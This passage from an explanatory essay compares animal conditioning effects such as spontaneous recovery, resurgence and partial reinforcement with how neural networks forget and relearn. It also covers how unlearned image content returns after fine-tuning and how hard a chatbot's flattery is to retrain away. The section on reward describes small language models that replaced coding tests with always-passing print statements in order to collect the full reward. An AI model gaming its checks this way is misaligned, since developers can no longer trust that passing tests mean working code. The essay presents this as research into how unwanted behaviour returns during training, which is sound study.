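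All of this happens within one prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed. Qiao's comparison with conditioning explicitly excludes the slower gradient training that changes those weights. The more common softmax attention has no exact counterpart among the conditioning models, although the softmax models in these tests didn't show recovery either. A chatbot's trained tendency to flatter people could therefore return for reasons that Qiao's experiments didn't test.

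### Recovery before a document comes round again

The closest parallel to delayed return in a network's weights comes from training in a repeated order. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with a billion weights on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten updates on each. They went through the articles five times in the same order. Normally, a network gets worse at predicting an article as it trains on others. On the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until around the 60th article, then fell. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten.

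The model never saw two articles in the same prompt, so it couldn't have learned their order from a prompt. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the other 99 articles on each pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until that article came up again. Larger models recovered more, as did models that took more updates on each article. Some image models also showed recovery.

Yang and colleagues think that training gradually makes neighboring articles similar to each other inside the network. Each time training moves from one article to the next, it starts from weights that fit the previous one, and over several passes the solutions for neighbors move closer together. The last article is also next to the first, so the solutions end up roughly in a circle. If T articles were evenly spaced around a perfect circle of radius R, the distance from the first article's solution after training had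 moved k places along would be

distance = 2R × sin(πk / T)

With 100 articles, this is greatest at the 50th and then falls, because training is then moving the weights back around the circle. The circle is only an approximation, since the actual peak came somewhat later and the weights followed a slowly tightening spiral.

Recovery during a repeated cycle is therefore very different from recovery after a rest. The model needs earlier passes in the same order and then further training on articles that have come to resemble the first, while a rat resting for two weeks gets neither. The model also lost its ability through training on other articles, whereas the rat had met the signal without the outcome. And the first article came back on every pass, so the model is more like an animal preparing for a regular meal than one returning to an empty feeder. If a company trained a model on the same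 subjects in the same order every month, an old habit might become stronger shortly before its subject was due, but shuffling the data should prevent this.

### Facts that return during other training

A network can also recover old knowledge without a cycle. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a network on invented biographies of two groups of people. They gave each group half of the possible answers to each question, so group A's hometowns came from one list of cities and group B's from another. They then trained the network on new people whose answers all came from B's lists. Its recall of the facts about group A collapsed almost at once, partly recovered as training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined again.

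The collapse happened because the network learned that hometown answers now came from B's list before it learned the individual facts. All questions about hometowns have similar wording, so this general lesson shifted the network's internal activity for everyone, including group A. The facts about A were still there, but B's cities now scored higher as answers.

The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales the network's internal activity to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, normalization leaves less room for the part of the activity that distinguishes one person from another. Let s be the size of the shift and u the size of the individual part. Apart from a factor that is always positive, a simplified version of the network follows

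change in s = uG − sI

G is how much the shared direction helps the network predict the new answers, and I is how much the individual parts help. At first G is positive, so the shift grows from zero. G soon drops to about zero, because the shared direction can favor B's list but can't pick a city from it. The new people's individual parts still point to wrong answers, which makes I negative, so the shift keeps growing. Once the network has learned the individual facts, I becomes positive and the shift starts to interfere with its predictions. Training then reduces the shift, and the facts about A reappear.

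When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the network's outputs, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. This is good evidence that the shift hid the old facts. They found the same sequence of collapse, recovery and decline when they taught OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary language model, random facts about invented people. The model didn't recover old facts when they taught it the makers of real products. They suggest that a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shift stayed useful. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts in both cases. But they tested only one ordinary language model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways.

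The curve closely resembles spontaneous recovery followed by slow forgetting, but the amount of training mattered only because it determined how well the network had learned the new facts. When Palit and colleagues changed the speed of training, the number of training steps needed to reach the lowest point varied by a factor of three, while accuracy on the new facts at that point stayed nearly the same. If fine-tuning had hidden a chatbot's flattery in this way, more of the same fine-tuning could bring it back, but time without training would not.

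There is also a geometrical reason why unrelated training might restore something. Suppose forgetting has moved the weights a distance r away from a good solution for an old task, and a new task then pulls them toward a point at distance d from that solution. The pull at first brings the weights closer to the old solution whenever

d × cos θ < r

where θ is the angle between the directions, seen from the old solution, of the current weights and the new target. In a network with 2,000 weights, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so the condition holds unless the new target is very far away.

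Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, tested this in a network of about that size. They trained it on one task, disturbed it with a second and then trained it on a third. Performance on the first task improved in 63 percent of 380 runs after one pass through the third task's data, but in fewer than half after five passes. They called this spontaneous recovery, although it required new training. The recovery was also weaker than the geometry predicts, probably because real training doesn't move the weights in straight lines toward random points.

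Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that when a simple linear network relearns some forgotten associations, its memory of the others improves if the forgetting came from random drift in the weights, but worsens if the weights had decayed toward zero.

Further training can bring back abilities that were removed from image generators, which is a practical problem. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to make the image generator Stable Diffusion unable to draw 100 celebrities. They then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities and used face-recognition software to measure how often it drew the original 100.

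| Erasure method | Erased celebrities recognized before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The developers of a safe model could therefore bring back unwanted content by accident, and the risk depends heavily on how they removed it. The new pictures were of the same general kind as the erased ones, which probably made the content more likely to return.

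### A tactic that returned because it paid

An abandoned behavior may also return because a new version of it earns a reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models to solve programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could also rewrite the tests, though nobody told them to.

During roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions usually failed the new tests too. They then mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. After about step 25, they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing them with print statements that always passed, which soon became their main strategy. The same sequence appeared with five random seeds for each model.

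The later version of the tactic earned the full reward, so the models were learning something that worked, even though a graph of how often they rewrote the tests would look like extinction followed by spontaneous recovery. The amount of reward the models could earn honestly also affected their return to cheating. With easier problems, one model kept solving them and never returned to cheating, though the other did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update, both models returned to cheating sooner.

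This is closer to resurgence, in which an old response returns when its replacement stops producing food. The comparison is still loose, because the rats in those experiments got nothing for going back to the first lever. Developers who see an old behavior return during reinforcement learning should therefore check whether training has started to reward it before concluding that it survived without reward.

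### Intermittent reward in a learner with one number

Partial reinforcement also raises the question of whether a network would be harder to correct if its developers had rewarded the unwanted behavior only some of the time. A very simple learner, one that stores everything it has learned in a single adjustable number, would not be. Two reward histories that end at the same number must lead to the same extinction, because the learner keeps no other record of them.

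Rewarding the behavior half as often for the same length of time leaves a weaker habit. Suppose the two-action learner starts with a 50 percent chance of flattering, and flattery earns 1 either every time or half the time, while honesty earns nothing. After 100 updates, the rewards switch, and honesty always earns 1 while flattery earns nothing. With a step size of 1, and ignoring random variation, the results are as follows.

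| | Flattery rewarded every time | Flattery rewarded half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of flattery after 100 updates | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| Updates until it falls to 50% | about 100 | about 50 |
| Updates until it falls to 10% | about 113 | about 63 |

The half-rewarded learner gives up flattery much sooner. If it trained for 200 updates instead of 100, it would reach 98.9 percent and then take exactly as long to change as the other learner. Doubling the size of its rewards would have the same effect. Intermittent reward does not make the habit last longer in any of these cases than its strength would suggest.

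Extra persistence must therefore come from something else that differs between the two histories. One possibility is a separate expectation that the reward will be missing. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a model of animal learning with such an expectation. In simulations, the model reproduced slower extinction after partial reinforcement in an experiment where each signal required a different response, and faster extinction in one where both signals required the same response.

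Training programs also keep information outside the weights. Adam, for example, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and takes smaller steps when this average is large. If a behavior earns a reward of 2 half the time instead of 1 every time, the average reward is the same but the average squared reward is twice as large. If the average squared gradient also doubles, the first steps after the rewards change could be about 30 percent smaller than after constant reward, which would slow extinction. With the usual settings, the contribution of past gradients to the running average halves after about 700 steps, and resetting the optimizer removes it at once.

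Some systems also store past outcomes and keep learning from them. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks repeatedly train on samples from their most recent observations. If such a system stored its last 1,000 observations, half of them would still be from before reward stopped when it had made 500 new ones. This would delay extinction after both continuous and intermittent reward, so it isn't enough to explain a partial reinforcement effect.

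A network also has far more than one number, so two reward histories could leave it giving the same answers with different weights. The network could then respond differently to further training depending on which history it had. The argument about the simple learner doesn't rule this out.

### Trying again and resisting retraining

An AI agent could persist after failures even if its weights were not hard to change. If a coding agent trains on tasks in which a download often fails twice and then works, it may learn to try again after two failures, as Capaldi's theory says a rat does. If the server later shuts down for good, the agent will keep trying for a while because the new failures resemble those that came before success in training. The models that played the locked-chest game had learned something similar.

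A tester can measure this kind of persistence by freezing the weights and counting how many times the agent tries within one task. Measuring resistance to retraining requires changing the rewards, continuing training and counting the updates until the behavior declines. The two measures can disagree. An agent that makes ten failed attempts in every task produces more failures for training to correct than one that stops after two, so the more persistent agent might be quicker to retrain.

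No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether intermittent reward makes a network's weights harder to retrain. Xu found that a shortcut in a video model was harder to remove when the penalty began later in training, but did not vary how regularly the shortcut had earned a reward.

### A yoked experiment that could be adapted

The closest available design comes from research on learned helplessness. In a 1967 experiment, pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could stop them by pressing a panel. The other dog was "yoked" to the first, so its own presses did nothing. Most of the yoked dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks they could have avoided.

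Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied this design to copies of a small language model. Each copy played a game in which it chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A, and its yoked twin received the same rewards whatever it chose. Schulz then kept only the weights, reset the optimizer and trained both copies on a new version of the game. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its choices improved more than its twin, by about 4 percentage points. The yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards, so the difference arose mostly because control over rewards helped the first group.

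But the two groups had also practiced different answers. In a second experiment, Schulz wrote the answers in advance, so that both copies in each pair trained on the same answers in the same order. Each update contained eight plays of the game. Two of the plays had the answer "B, then A", and two plays were rewarded. One copy always received its rewards for that answer, while its twin received them for plays chosen at random. On a new three-step task, the average gain over the first eight updates was 8.7 points larger for the copies consistently rewarded for "B, then A" than for their twins, and the difference was positive in all 16 pairs.

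A network's reward history can therefore change how fast it learns later, even when the answers it trained on and the number of rewards were the same. In the first experiment, some of the faster learners had started behind their twins, so their answers before the new task would have been a poor guide to how fast they would learn it. But Schulz compared rewards given for a particular answer with rewards given regardless of the answer, rather than comparing continuous with partial reinforcement. The advantage was also small in the test most like retraining, in which the new game rewarded the reverse of the old answer. In a replication with eight new starting models, it was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. That test is hard to interpret because all the copies had been practicing the reversed answer in another game.

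To study partial reinforcement, an experimenter could again give both copies the same written answers, but reward one copy with 1 point for every "B, then A" and the other with 2 points half the time, so that the total reward is the same. Rewarding only one of the two correct plays in each update would not work, however, because Schulz's program subtracts the average of the other seven rewards from each reward. With two rewards of 1, each correct play counts for 6/7, for a total of 12/7. With one reward of 2 and one of 0, they count for 2 and −2/7, which also total 12/7. Since the two plays are identical, the updates would be identical too.

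The schedule would have to vary between updates, with both correct plays earning 2 points on half the updates and nothing on the rest. But when all eight plays earn nothing, none differs from the average, so the rewards don't change the weights. The unrewarded updates would therefore be like the rests that Humphreys gave some of his students, rather than the trials on which others saw the light without the puff. To make a missing reward change the weights, the experimenter could add a version that compares each reward with a running average of earlier rewards.

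After this training, the experimenter would choose saved copies that give the old answer equally often, keep only their weights and train them toward a different answer. Other runs would also keep the optimizer's memory, to see how much it contributes. Each copy should also learn an unrelated task, because Schulz suspects that models learn more slowly later if their earlier rewards depended less on their answers, as with an unreliable grader. Slower learning by the partially rewarded copies on both tasks would support this suspicion, but if they were slower only to give up the old answer, the result would be much closer to what Humphreys found.
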